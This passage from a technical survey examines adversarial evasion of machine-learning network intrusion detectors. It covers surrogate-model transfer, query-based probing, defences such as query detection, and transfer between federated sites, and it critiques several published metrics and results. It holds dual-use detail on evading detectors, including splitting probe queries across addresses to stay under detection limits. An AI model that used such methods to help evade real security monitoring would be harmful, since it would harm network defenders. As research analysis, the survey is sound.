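where g is the quantity the attacker wants to change, u is a random direction and σ sets how far away the comparison point lies. The estimate is informative only if some of those points fall on the other side of a threshold. With this method, and a surrogate that combined trees with neural networks, they evaded the random forest on the Kitsune botnet traffic 62.76% of the time and XGBoost 59.40%.

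## What a surrogate model needs

So far we have assumed that the attacker already has a surrogate. An attacker who never contacts the target must build one from public data, traffic captured elsewhere and guesses about how the target works.

Building a surrogate without querying the target is stealthier, because repeated test inputs leave patterns in the target's logs and can set off rate limits, as Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) point out in *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS*. However, the attacker finds out whether the guesses about the target were right only when the real attack succeeds or fails.

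The attacker has to choose features, training data, labels and a type of model for the surrogate. None of these needs to match the target's exactly, but some mismatches reduce transfer much more than others.

### Overlapping features

A surrogate can guide changes only to the features it has. If it uses the byte count but the target ignores it, lowering the count doesn't change the target's score. The opposite mismatch is harder to foresee. For example, slowing the connection may lower the surrogate's score but raise the target's if only the target uses the mean gap between packets.

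Zhang and colleagues measured the loss by building surrogates from only some of the target's features. The table shows their attack's success rate against AlertNet (an ordinary neural network), a random forest, and FS-Net (a recurrent network that reads packet sequences).

| Share of the target's features known | AlertNet | Random forest | FS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 65% | 35% |
| 20% | 67% | 77% | 47% |
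| 40% | 86.85% | 99.85% | 56.85% |
| 80% | 98.22% | 99.85% | 89.12% |
| 100% | 98.22% | 99.85% | 96.12% |

An attacker who knew 40% of the features did as well against the forest as one who knew them all, but did almost 40 percentage points worse against FS-Net. Zhang and colleagues attribute the generally high success rates to the small number of features their attack changes, because it works as long as the target uses those few. If so, which features the attacker knows matters more than how many. An attacker who knew 40% of the features but none of the fragile ones would presumably have a much lower success rate than those in the table.

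Two detectors can also have the same feature list but rely on different features in it. To measure this, the same study compared the sets of fragile features in pairs of models using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If one model's fragile features are duration, idle time and packet gap, and another's are duration, idle time and packet size, the sets share two of four features, so the similarity is 0.5.

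Transfer rose with this similarity across five models. With AlertNet as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 35% of the time at a similarity of 0.42 and 92% of the time at 0.5. That is a large jump for such a small difference, so I doubt similarity is the only cause.

### Similar training data

An attacker may have too little data or the wrong kind. The amount seems to matter little. When Zhang and colleagues trained the surrogate on a random 1% of the target's training set, the attack still succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the target. The surrogate was the same type of model as the target, so the experiment supports the claim that a small sample is enough if it comes from the right traffic and the attacker has also guessed the right type of model. It doesn't support their conclusion that high success rates are possible even when the target's dataset is unavailable, because the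 1% came from that dataset.

Training a surrogate on the wrong kind of traffic is a more serious problem, and studies often avoid it. Ennaji and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that trained the surrogate and the target on the same data, which a real attacker would rarely have.

One of the fragile features in CIC-IDS2017 shows what could go wrong. Zhang and colleagues divided the values of a timing feature, the total time between packets sent in the forward direction, into 14 equal ranges. Malicious flows all fell into one range, while benign flows appeared in all 14. A small change in timing is therefore enough to move a malicious flow to where the training data contain only benign ones. Now suppose that the target's owner had trained it on several botnets whose timings filled six of the ranges. The same small change would probably leave the flow among known attacks, and nothing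 in the surrogate would warn the attacker. (A former client of a federated system is better placed, because it holds some of the real training traffic.)

Benign training data can also mislead an attacker if it comes from a different kind of network. An attacker who trains on office traffic learns to imitate it, but that traffic may look odd in a factory where machines exchange short messages every second.

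### Usable labels

A classifier learns its boundary from labelled examples. The attacker can get malicious examples fairly easily, either by generating them or by downloading the public malicious traffic that security engineers often use to train detectors. Benign examples are harder to get, because a capture from a live network has no labels, and treating all of it as benign will mislabel any attacks it contains.

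Labeling errors move the surrogate's decision boundary. Suppose a capture contains many slow scans, and the attacker labels them benign. The surrogate may then accept any scan below 2,000 bytes per second, whereas a target trained on correct labels accepts scans only below 1,000. A scan slowed to 1,900 bytes per second would evade the surrogate, but the target would detect it.

Two owners may also label the same traffic differently. One company's detector might treat its own staff's vulnerability scans as benign, while a public dataset labels every scan malicious.

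Zhang and colleagues assume that the surrogate and the target use the same set of labels, and they don't test what happens when the labels differ. An attacker who is willing to probe the target can use its outputs as labels. An attacker can also avoid the need for matching labels by using a surrogate that learns from benign traffic alone, such as an autoencoder.

### A surrogate made of several models

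The wrong type of surrogate model can make an attack fail even when everything else matches. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, examples made on a small neural network almost never fooled tree models trained on the same features. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is a neural network or a tree model therefore has good reason to make examples that fool both.

That is the idea behind their method, ETA (2024). Its surrogate is an ensemble that contains both differentiable models, such as neural networks, and non-differentiable ones, such as random forests. The attack adds up the members' malicious scores, each multiplied by a weight, and looks for a small change that lowers the total. For a flow x, a change δ and members f_1 to f_n with weights w_1 to w_n, it solves

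min over δ, max over w, of Σ w_i · g(x, δ, f_i) − γ · ‖w − 1/n‖²,

where g is a member's malicious score for the altered flow plus a penalty for the size of the change. The maximisation moves weight towards the members that are hardest to fool. The last term holds the weights near equality, more tightly when γ is large.

Suppose, for example, that the ensemble has one network and one forest, each with an alarm threshold of 0.5. One alteration lowers the network's score to 0.05 but leaves the forest's at 0.75. Another lowers both to 0.42. With equal weights, the attack selects the first because its average is slightly lower, at 0.40 against 0.42, although the forest would still raise an alarm. If the weights change to 0.2 for the network and 0.8 for the forest, the first alteration scores 0.61 and the second still scores 0.42, so the attack selects the second, which evades both models.

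ETA then decides which features to change. It borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where the value divides a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and the winnings v(S) are the reduction in the model's expected loss when it can use the set of features S. With d features in total, feature i has the value

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

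summed over every set S that leaves i out. In words, the value is the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features.

For example, duration alone might reduce the loss by 0.30, packet length alone by 0.20, and the two features together by 0.40. Duration then contributes 0.30 if it is added first and 0.20 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 0.25. Packet length contributes 0.20 or 0.10, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to the joint reduction of 0.40, and neither feature gets full credit for information that both carry.

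ETA combines this value with the feature's sensitivity, the success rate of an attack on that feature alone. On the botnet traffic, flow duration and mean packet length were equally important, at 0.025 each, but attacks that changed only the duration always succeeded, while those that changed only the packet length succeeded 5% of the time. ETA keeps features that rank high in importance and have a sensitivity above a cut-off. The published classification doesn't follow the cut-off strictly. It lists the count of PSH flags, a marker in packet headers, as robust with a sensitivity of 0.67, although the default cut-off is 0.33.

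Once the features are chosen, ETA repeats a cycle. Because the trees have no usable gradient, it estimates the slope of the weighted score from random nearby points, then takes a step. It repairs the result by restoring any feature that must stay fixed, pulling values back into their valid ranges and recalculating features that depend on others. Finally, it updates the weights. ETA stops when the altered flow evades the surrogate or it reaches its iteration limit.

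### How well the mixed surrogate works

Zhang and colleagues tested ETA on eight sets of traffic, four from CIC-IDS2017 (botnet, denial of service, password guessing and web attacks) and four from Kitsune. They report an average success rate of over 70% against ten targets. The best of five other attacks averaged about 46% across the eight sets.

The detailed results for Kitsune's botnet traffic show where the gain comes from. The first attack in the table uses a neural surrogate, and the second uses a mixed ensemble without ETA's feature selection or shifting weights. Averages over several targets are calculated from the study's individual figures.

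| Target | Neural surrogate | Plain ensemble | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four feed-forward networks (average) | 95.1% | 51.9% | 84.0% |
| Two packet-sequence models (average) | 86.3% | 56.0% | 82.7% |
| Random forest | 12.1% | 14.0% | 62.8% |
| XGBoost | 18.1% | 10.3% | 59.4% |
| KitNET, an autoencoder-based anomaly detector | 2.6% | 2.6% | 69.7% |
| DiFF-RF, a forest-based anomaly detector | 45.0% | 25.2% | 56.8% |
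| All ten targets (average) | 63.1% | 37.2% | 75.0% |

ETA did worse than the neural surrogate against all four feed-forward networks, by about 3 percentage points on DeepNet and about 14 on each of the others. It did better only against trees and anomaly detectors. An attacker who knows that the target is a neural network would therefore do better with a neural surrogate, while the mixed surrogate is the safer choice for one who doesn't know the target's type. The plain ensemble's poor results suggest that adding a forest to the surrogate isn't enough by itself, although that attack differs from ETA in other ways.

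These success rates may overstate transfer. Before any attack, the two packet-sequence models detected only 84% and 85% of the malicious flows. Unless the researchers first removed the flows that these models missed, some of the successes against them were flows that would have evaded detection unaltered.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test on a laboratory network of 12 servers, where the attacker knew 10% of the data and half the features. They collected 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious flows for each kind of attack. The detection rate fell from 92% to 12% for botnet traffic, from 95% to 5% for password guessing, from 97% to 13% for port scans and from 98% to 16% for denial of service. This is better evidence than the test with 1% of the data, because the attacker was missing some of both the data and the features. However, the attacker's data and features still came from the same small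 network as the target's, and the researchers describe their method as altering features to mimic an attack on traffic, without directly modifying packets.

Ennaji and colleagues object that ETA's feature selection assumes that the surrogate and the target rank features similarly, and that this assumption fails when the attacker knows only some of the features. The attack often still worked with partial feature lists, which partly answers the objection. But these results don't address a target trained on another organisation's traffic, where the ranking might change.

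### A linear surrogate for autoencoders

When the attacker knows the type of target, an exact copy may not be the best surrogate. An autoencoder detector learns from benign traffic to compress a flow into fewer numbers and reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar traffic well, so it treats a large reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖² for a flow x and its reconstruction x̂, as a sign of an attack. To evade the detector, the attacker has to bring this error below a threshold.

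*Toward Transferable Adversarial Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) first tried attacks from image research on autoencoder-based detectors, while limiting what could change in the traffic. Attacks that took many small steps worked better than those that took one. Techniques designed to improve transfer between image models helped little, which the study attributes to attackers being able to change fewer features in traffic than in images.

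The study then modified the surrogate, an ordinary autoencoder, by removing its activation functions (the non-linear operations between layers) and keeping the rest of its structure. This produced a linear autoencoder, whose layers together amount to one matrix multiplication and an added constant. Examples made on it transferred significantly better, for both gradient-based and optimisation-based attacks. According to Ennaji and colleagues, the targets included a variational autoencoder, and the attacker knew the feature extractor and had some normal samples.

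A small example shows one way removing the activations can help. Suppose benign flows have two scaled features that rise together in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. The target reconstructs a malicious flow at (2, 1) as the nearest point on that line, (1.2, 1.6), so the error is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which is above the threshold of 0.3.

A linear surrogate that has learned the same line produces the same reconstruction. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to lower the first feature and raise the second. A step of length 0.5 moves the flow to (1.6, 1.3), where the target's error is 0.25 and the flow passes.

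Suppose the attacker's surrogate has a single internal unit, with a common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs. If the unit outputs zero for this flow, the surrogate's reconstruction is (0, 0), and the attacker follows the gradient by lowering both features. A step of the same length moves the flow to about (1.55, 0.78), where the target's error is 0.60 and it raises an alarm.

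The activation made the surrogate's gradient depend on chance details of its training, whereas the linear version has no units that switch on or off. This fits the finding by Demontis and colleagues that examples from simple surrogates transfer better, but it is only a plausible explanation of the improvement. If benign traffic forms several separate clusters, a linear autoencoder can't model them separately, and its gradient may point to the empty space between them.

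### Scoring the similarity

If success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, it would be useful to measure the resemblance. Ennaji and colleagues propose the Transferability Feasibility Score (TFS) for this:

TFS = α · F + β · A + γ · D.

F is feature alignment, the Jaccard similarity of the two feature lists F_s and F_t (the surrogate's and the target's):

F = |F_s ∩ F_t| / |F_s ∪ F_t|.

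A is architectural similarity, calculated from the models' lists of hyperparameters P_s and P_t, which are settings such as the number of layers or trees:

A = 1 − ‖P_s − P_t‖ / ‖P_t‖.

D is data homogeneity, calculated from the Wasserstein distance W between the two sets of training data, which measures how much one would have to move one distribution to turn it into the other:

D = 1 / (1 + W).

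The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. Ennaji and colleagues choose them by linear regression so that the score best predicts observed attack success.

The name is confusing because a high score means an unrealistic attack, in which the attacker had a near copy of the target. That rarely happens in practice. A low score means the attack relied less on similarity. The score is therefore supposed to rise with an attack's success and fall with its realism. That makes some sense, but a score of 0.5 can then be interpreted in more than one way, and Ennaji and colleagues sometimes treat a higher score as a sign that transfer is more feasible.

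### A test on one pair of models

To test the score, Ennaji and colleagues reproduced the attack from *Adv-Bot* (Debicha, Cochez and colleagues, 2023). They used the TCP traffic in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a later benchmark from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. The target was a random forest of 200 trees that used six features: duration, total packets, incoming bytes, outgoing bytes, bytes per second and packets per second. The surrogate was a neural network with three hidden layers of 128 units that used the first four features.

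The attack moves some combination of the four features towards their averages for benign traffic, recalculates the rates, and checks the surrogate's label. If the surrogate still labels the flow malicious, the attack tries other combinations and larger steps.

The forest's accuracy fell only from 0.99 to 0.87, but its recall on distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) traffic, the share of such flows that it detected, fell to 0.00. Overall accuracy stayed high because most of the flows were benign, about 89% judging from the reported figures. A detector that labelled everything benign would therefore have been slightly more accurate than the forest under attack.

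For this pair of models, Ennaji and colleagues report a feature alignment of 1.0, an architectural similarity of −0.6061, a data homogeneity of 0.6096 and an overall score of 0.52, but several of these numbers are unreliable.

By the paper's own formula, the feature alignment should be 4/6, or 0.67, rather than 1.0, because the lists share four of six features. The other two are rates that can be calculated from those four, so the surrogate did have all the information that the target had. But Jaccard similarity counts only matching names, so justifying 1.0 on this basis would require a different measure.

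The architectural term has a deeper problem because it subtracts one list of hyperparameters from another, which requires the entries to correspond, and a forest's settings have no counterparts in a network. Matching the forest's 200 trees with the 128 units in each hidden layer gives a similarity of 1 − 72/200 = 0.64, and matching them with all 384 hidden units gives 0.08, but neither number is meaningful. Ennaji and colleagues state that the term runs from 0 to 1 and interpret the negative result as a severe mismatch, but the formula falls below zero whenever the distance exceeds the norm of the target's list. Its value also depends on the units of measurement and on which settings one includes.

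The data term is more sensible but hard to interpret. A homogeneity of 0.6096 corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of about 0.64. The researchers scaled every feature to the range 0 to 1, so for a single feature the distance can't exceed 1 and the homogeneity can't fall below 0.5. If they averaged over features, 0.61 would indicate quite different data rather than the "moderate similarity" they report. If they measured distance across all the features together, the minimum homogeneity would be different. The term also ignores the traffic's labels, so it would miss the labelling problems described earlier.

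### What one pair cannot establish

The regression needs several pairs of models, and this test has one. With a single row of data and three unknown weights, the matrix that the formula has to invert has no inverse. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 leaves a whole family of solutions. Using the reported terms,

0.70 × 1.0 + 0.30 × (−0.6061) + 0 × 0.6096 ≈ 0.52,

and

0 × 1.0 + 0.07 × (−0.6061) + 0.93 × 0.6096 ≈ 0.52.

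A score of 0.52 could therefore come from giving feature alignment 70% of the weight or none, and the paper doesn't report its fitted weights. With the corrected alignment of 0.67, the score could be anything from about 0.29 to 0.52, assuming no weight is negative.

The abstract of *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* also claims that the score and actual success rates are highly correlated. Calculating a correlation requires several configurations, because each one supplies only one score and one success rate.

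The attack defeated the forest completely on DDoS traffic, even though Ennaji and colleagues consider the difference in architecture a serious obstacle, and neural networks made poor surrogates for trees in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. This is probably because the attack doesn't use the surrogate's gradient. It moves inputs towards the average of the benign data and uses the surrogate mainly to decide when to stop. Tramèr and colleagues similarly fooled different image models by moving inputs towards another class's average. An attack of this kind needs good benign data and the right features, but it can work even if the surrogate is a different type of model from the target.

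To find out how much each factor matters, researchers would have to vary the features, data, labels and model type separately across many pairs of surrogate and target models, and measure the transfer rate for each pair. They would also have to keep the attack fixed, since a mismatch that stops one attack may hardly affect another.

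## What probing adds and what it costs

In probing, an attacker sends test traffic past the target and sees what happens to it. Each test input is called a query, and the results leave the attacker with less to guess. The attacker can use them to label training data for a surrogate, or can search for an evasive alteration on the target itself. In both cases, a query is more useful when the detector reveals more.

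### What a detector reveals

Suppose the infected camera slows its traffic from 6,000 to 5,000 bytes per second, and the malicious score falls from 0.93 to 0.85. An attacker who can see scores learns that slowing down helps. One who sees only labels gets "malicious" both times and learns only that the change was too small. Blocked connections give the attacker the same yes-or-no information, but less reliably, because a lost packet or a server that is switched off looks like a block. If the detector raises an alarm without blocking the connection, the attacker sees nothing.

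Intrusion detectors often give an attacker no direct response. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that alerts go to the administrator's console. The attacker may have to wait until someone reviews them and changes a policy, and then work out which test flow caused the change. An online image classifier, by contrast, returns an answer for every image.

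Apruzzese and colleagues describe three situations in which an attacker gets direct feedback. The detector may be connected to a system that blocks malicious traffic automatically. The attacker may have access to the detector's logs or console, though this is unlikely. Or the detector may be a commercial product that the attacker can buy and probe in private, although the attacker must find out which product the target uses and imitate the target's network. Probing the real target also risks detection, and spacing out the queries to avoid notice can take days or weeks. They conclude that the most realistic attacks use no feedback.

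Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, are less pessimistic about the attacker's chances. They assume a detector that sits in the traffic's path and drops or slows whatever it labels malicious, which they say is the default in open-source products of this kind. An outside attacker can then treat any reply from the destination as a pass and silence as a block. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that automatic blocking is common, but add that the attacker has to know that it is in place and applies to the traffic in question. The two groups disagree mostly about how easily an attacker could learn how a given network is set up.

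### Queries as labels for a surrogate

In substitute training, the target labels the surrogate's training data. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), an early paper by Papernot and others, describes the loop. The attacker queries the target with a small set of inputs, trains a surrogate on the answers, and then creates new inputs by moving the old ones in the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest. For an input x that the target labelled y,

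x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F_y(x)/∂x),

where F_y is the surrogate's output for label y, and λ sets the size of the step and may be negative. The attacker queries the target with the new inputs, adds them to the training set, retrains the surrogate and repeats.

Suppose the target blocks flows above 3,200 bytes per second. Two queries show that a flow at 1,000 passes and one at 6,000 doesn't, so the boundary is somewhere between them. With λ = −2,000, the next two inputs are at 3,000 and 4,000. The first passes and the second doesn't, which narrows the range from 5,000 to 1,000. The new inputs tend to fall where the surrogate is least certain, so its boundary can come close to the target's even if its overall accuracy remains poor.

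The training set doubles in every round. Starting from n inputs, ρ rounds take n · 2^ρ queries, which for 50 inputs and six rounds is 3,200. Papernot and colleagues reduced this by letting the set double for only the first σ rounds and then adding a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs, κ, in each later round. The total is then

n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ).

With σ = 3 and κ = 100, the same six rounds take 400 + 300 = 700 queries.

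*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the method also works against decision trees, because only the surrogate needs a gradient. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) reports success rates of 96.19% and 88.94% against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, respectively. However, those services return a prediction for every query and accept any valid image. With network flows, shifting every feature according to the sign of its gradient would often break the relations between features.

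There is less evidence from network traffic. Ennaji and colleagues describe a study by Adeke that combined a surrogate with query-based gradient estimates on the IoT-23 and UNSW-NB15 datasets. Adeke trained the surrogate and the target on the same data, so the study can't show how well queries make up for not having the target's training data.

### Searching the target directly

The attacker can also do without a surrogate. If the target returns scores, zeroth-order methods estimate its gradient by finite differences. Rosenberg and colleagues give the formula used by one such attack, ZOO:

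∂f/∂x_i ≈ [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / 2h,

where f is the score, h is a small number and e_i changes only feature i. Each feature takes two queries. With 40 features, one estimate of the gradient takes 80 queries, and an attack of 20 steps takes 1,600, all to alter a single malicious flow. At one query a minute, that is nearly 27 hours; at one every ten minutes, it is 11 days.

If the attacker can change only ten of the features, the number of queries falls to 400. Averaging over ten random directions instead of testing every feature would also take 400 queries, but the estimate would be noisier. The formula requires changing one feature at a time, which is often impossible because features are linked. In practice, an attacker could measure slopes only along changes that can occur in real traffic.

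A direct search needs new queries for every flow, so altering 100 flows would take 160,000 queries. A surrogate built with 3,200 queries would serve for all 100, but some of the resulting examples would fail to transfer.

If the attacker sees only labels, finite differences are nearly always zero, because two neighbouring flows usually get the same label. The attacker can search for the boundary instead. If a flow at 2,000 bytes per second passes and one at 6,000 doesn't, the attacker tests 4,000, then the middle of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. Ten queries narrow the range to about 4 bytes per second. Choosing a direction in which the boundary is close is harder and takes most of the queries.

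### TIKI-TAKA

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras (2022) measured the costs of probing. They used their TIKI-TAKA framework to test three neural detectors trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018: a feed-forward network, a convolutional network, and a convolutional network with recurrent layers. All three were about 98.7% accurate at separating malicious from benign flows.

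The attacker saw only whether the detector labelled a flow malicious, and could alter 22 features, mostly timing features, by at most 20% each. An altered flow counted as a failure if its features contradicted one another, for example if its average packet gap exceeded its maximum gap. The researchers changed feature values but did not send traffic.

They adapted five attacks from image research. Pointwise adds random noise until the flow evades detection, then resets each feature to its original value if the flow still evades detection. Boundary starts with a large change and takes random steps that shrink it, keeping only the steps that leave the flow undetected. HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the direction of the boundary from the labels of nearby points and uses the halving search described above. Opt-Attack searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest, and NES estimates a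 gradient from random samples. The table shows the results on 50,000 malicious flows.

| Attack | Feed-forward | Convolutional | With recurrent layers | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 35.7% | 21.9% | 35.2% | 357 |
| Opt-Attack | 34.1% | 20.7% | 23.6% | 9,496 |
| Boundary | 35.6% | 20.1% | 35.0% | 29,793 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 35.7% | 20.1% | 35.7% | 54,093 |
| NES | 27.7% | 16.1% | 6.3% | 94,905 |

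The simplest attack did about as well as any other and used far fewer queries. But the last column understates how many queries the attacks need, because it leaves out those used on flows that never evaded detection. If failed flows took as many queries as successful ones, Pointwise would need about 1,150 queries for each flow that evaded detection.

The success rates also include some flows that needed no alteration. The detectors already missed most infiltration traffic, which made up about a tenth of the sample. It evaded detection about 56% of the time, which accounts for nearly 6 percentage points of each attack's overall rate. The detectors missed it partly because the researchers had removed three timing features, including flow duration, that the alterations might have affected. Restoring one of them raised infiltration detection above 97%. Removing the features probably helped the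 attacker too, since they would have shown a real change in timing.

### TIKI-TAKA's defences

In the first defence, all three detectors examine each flow, which passes only if they all classify it as benign. The five attacks' average success rate fell from 26.9% against single detectors to 11.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The second is adversarial training, on about 3.5 million examples made with full access to the detectors. This lowered the attacks' average success rate by 5.8 percentage points, to 17.1%, across the three detectors and their combination. But in one case the training made an attack more effective, with NES succeeding 12.5 points more often against the recurrent detector.

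The third defence detects the probing itself. Successive queries in a search resemble one another, so the detector keeps a buffer of the last 500 flows from each IP address. A small neural network maps each flow to three numbers so that similar flows lie close together. If a new flow's average distance to its 200 nearest neighbours in the buffer is below a threshold, the system treats the address as an attacker's and can block it.

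This defence caught four of the attacks at their 201st query, as soon as the buffer held 200 neighbours, and Opt-Attack by about the 208th. It raised no false alarms on traffic simulated from the training set. Added to adversarial training, it cut the success rate of NES to zero and of the other attacks to about 6%. Most of the remaining successes took a single query, so the detector had missed those flows in the first place. On the older CIC-IDS2017 dataset, the combined defences stopped everything except some infiltration traffic.

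These results depend on the attacker using one address. An attacker who split Pointwise's 357 queries evenly between two addresses would send fewer than 180 from each, and neither buffer would reach 200. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras did not test this.

### Probing for a policy

More recent work reuses the results of probing across many flows. Liu and colleagues' attack, NetMasquerade, starts with a model that generates realistic packet sizes and gaps between packets, having been trained on more than a million benign flows from an internet backbone. A smaller network then learns by reinforcement where in a malicious flow to use them, making at most ten changes. The reward depends on whether the flow gets past the detector, with penalties for altering it too much or weakening the attack. Once trained, the network can alter further flows without any feedback from the detector.

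Liu and colleagues sent real packets to test six detectors against 12 kinds of malicious traffic. Their attack evaded detection 96.65% of the time on average, ranging from 91.77% on Kitsune to 98.78% on Whisper. The same number of random timing changes succeeded only 11% to 22% of the time, depending on the detector. The success rate counts every malicious flow that went undetected, including any that would have evaded detection unaltered, but the low success rate of random changes suggests there were few of those.

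They also limited the number of probes. Against NetBeacon, a detector that runs on network switches, the attack reached on average 35.6% of its eventual success rate after 200 probes, 70.4% after 500 and 88.9% after 1,000. If TIKI-TAKA's query detection recognised these probes as similar, it would stop an attacker with one address at about a third of the eventual success rate. But Liu and colleagues assume the attacker controls a botnet and so has many addresses.

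Researchers disagree on how practical probing is. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, rate query-based attacks as low in real-world feasibility and boundary search as medium, and propose an attack designed to interact with the target as little as possible. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) rates query-based attacks as moderately feasible and boundary search as highly practical when an attacker sees only final decisions. Query counts in TIKI-TAKA's results range from 357 to almost 95,000, so a single rating for either category means little.

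### Probing one node to attack another

A company may have a closely watched head office and a branch whose logs nobody reads. If both sites block traffic that their detectors label malicious, an attacker would prefer to probe the branch and use the result at head office. In the experiments described so far, the attacker probed and attacked the same detector, so most of what follows is inferred from how the systems work.

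If both sites run the same model, as they do with copies of a central detector or after plain FedAvg, probing the branch is as good as probing head office. (A client of the federation already has the model and has no need to probe.)

The sites must also use the same threshold. A label-only search tends to stop just past the boundary. In TIKI-TAKA, the examples from Boundary and HopSkipJumpAttack received an average benign probability of about 59%, when 50% was enough to pass. A head office that required 60% would block a typical example. A slower route to head office could also change the timing features, even if the attacker sent the same packets.

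Head office might also have a newer version of the model. That may help less than expected, because after adversarial training TIKI-TAKA's three detectors still missed 40% to 53% of the examples that had fooled their earlier versions.

If the sites run personalised or separately trained models, the branch's model is only a surrogate. Queries to it reveal only its own decision boundary, however many the attacker sends, and the example still has to transfer. The closest test is TIKI-TAKA's comparison of its three detectors, which had different architectures but the same training data. Of the examples that fooled the feed-forward detector, 22% also fooled the convolutional one, while 70% of those that fooled the convolutional detector also fooled the feed-forward one. When the detectors also had to name the type of attack, 90% of the recurrent detector's examples fooled the feed-forward one.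 These rates include any flows that the second detector would have missed anyway.

The success rates give a rough idea of what the attacker loses by relying on transfer. Probing the feed-forward detector produced evasive versions of 33.8% of the flows, averaged over the five attacks. If 22% of those transferred, about 7.4% of the flows would evade the convolutional detector, compared with 19.8% when the attacker probed that detector directly. The loss might be larger or smaller between sites with different training data, and would presumably be smaller between personalised models that share most of their layers.

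### Pooling the logs

Identical models also let the attacker divide the queries among sites. Suppose five sites run the same detector, each with TIKI-TAKA's query detection, and an attacker sends 1,000 queries from one address, 200 to each site. No site exceeds its 200-query limit, so none raises an alarm, but the attacker gets 1,000 consistent answers. If the sites sent their records to a shared buffer, it would reach that limit after the first 200 queries.

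Dividing the queries across sites helps the attacker less when the models are personalised, because the sites may classify the same flow differently. A flow at 2,500 bytes per second might pass at one site and not at another, and a surrogate trained on both answers would have a blurred decision boundary.

Sharing alerts alone would not be enough to recognise a search for the boundary, because a query that passes raises no alert. *ADAPTD* (2026), for example, models a defender who collects alerts from several subnetworks to estimate how far an intruder has progressed. The defender also needs records of the flows that got through. Members of a federation may be unwilling to share these, since keeping traffic private is a common reason for federating. They could share the three numbers that TIKI-TAKA computes for each flow, although someone would have to check how much could be inferred about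 the traffic from them.

An attacker with many addresses is harder to catch, even with pooled logs, because the defender would have to compare flows from different addresses. A buffer of 500 flows would then be far too small. Liu and colleagues cite about 500 flows per second as the normal load of one data-centre server, so the buffer would hold only one second of that server's traffic. A larger buffer would contain many innocent flows that resemble one another, such as those from thousands of devices fetching the same software update. TIKI-TAKA's threshold already classes 10% of dissimilar pairs as similar. It raised no false alarms when tested one address at a time, but that result might not hold when flows are compared across addresses.

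## Transfer between separately trained detectors

When each site has its own detector and shares only its alarms, an attacker has to rely on transfer between separately trained models. These models may differ only in their random initialization, or also in architecture, training data, or both. Transfer usually gets harder as the models differ more, but published transfer rates for what looks like the same situation range from 0% to 100%.

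### A different random start

Two networks with the same design and training data still end up with different weights, because training starts from random numbers. Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of transfer between such networks on traffic data in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They trained two networks with the same layers on the UNSW-NB15 benchmark, changing only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that moves an input across a model's decision boundary, fooled the first network on 99.99% of flows, and the same examples fooled the second on 99.80%.

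This figure overstates evasion because it counts any wrong label as a success, including a false alarm on a benign flow. Transfer was lower when the attack had to make malicious flows look benign. The attack also changed flows without enforcing the constraints that real traffic must satisfy.

A preprint by Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, measures transfer at three limits on the size of the changes. The surrogate and one of the targets were separately trained multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, and both learned from CIC-IDS2017. With features scaled from 0 to 1, projected gradient descent (PGD) overturned 29% of the target's correct labels when each feature could move by 0.01, 64% at 0.03 and 69% at 0.05. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step instead of many,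 overturned 18%, 29% and 36% at the same limits. Even between two networks of the same type, whether most adversarial examples transfer can depend on how much the attacker may change each feature.

### A different architecture

*Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues, 2021 preprint, published 2022) compared two convolutional networks, one with nine convolutional layers and one with 15. Both were trained separately on each of three datasets. Only N-BaIoT contains intrusion traffic, which comes from nine commercial devices infected with the Mirai and BASHLITE botnets. The DGA dataset contains domain names, some generated by malware to reach its control servers, and RIPE Atlas contains internet measurements.

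They used PGD, DeepFool and three other attacks. I-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps, L-BFGS searches for a small change by numerical optimisation, and JSMA changes only the features with the most influence on the output. With different settings for some attacks, transfer between the two architectures on the same data produced 35 results. Five of them were clear successes:

| Data | Surrogate and target | Attack | Success on target |
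|---|---|---|---|
| N-BaIoT | 9 layers to 15 | JSMA, larger step | 100% |
| N-BaIoT | 15 layers to 9 | JSMA, smaller step | 99.6% |
| DGA | 15 layers to 9 | I-FGSM, step 0.01 | 100% |
| DGA | 15 layers to 9 | I-FGSM, step 0.001 | 100% |
| DGA | 15 layers to 9 | L-BFGS | 63% |

A sixth reached 50.2%, and the other 29 were at or below 41%, many at zero. The attacks nearly always fooled the surrogate, so the low figures were due to poor transfer.

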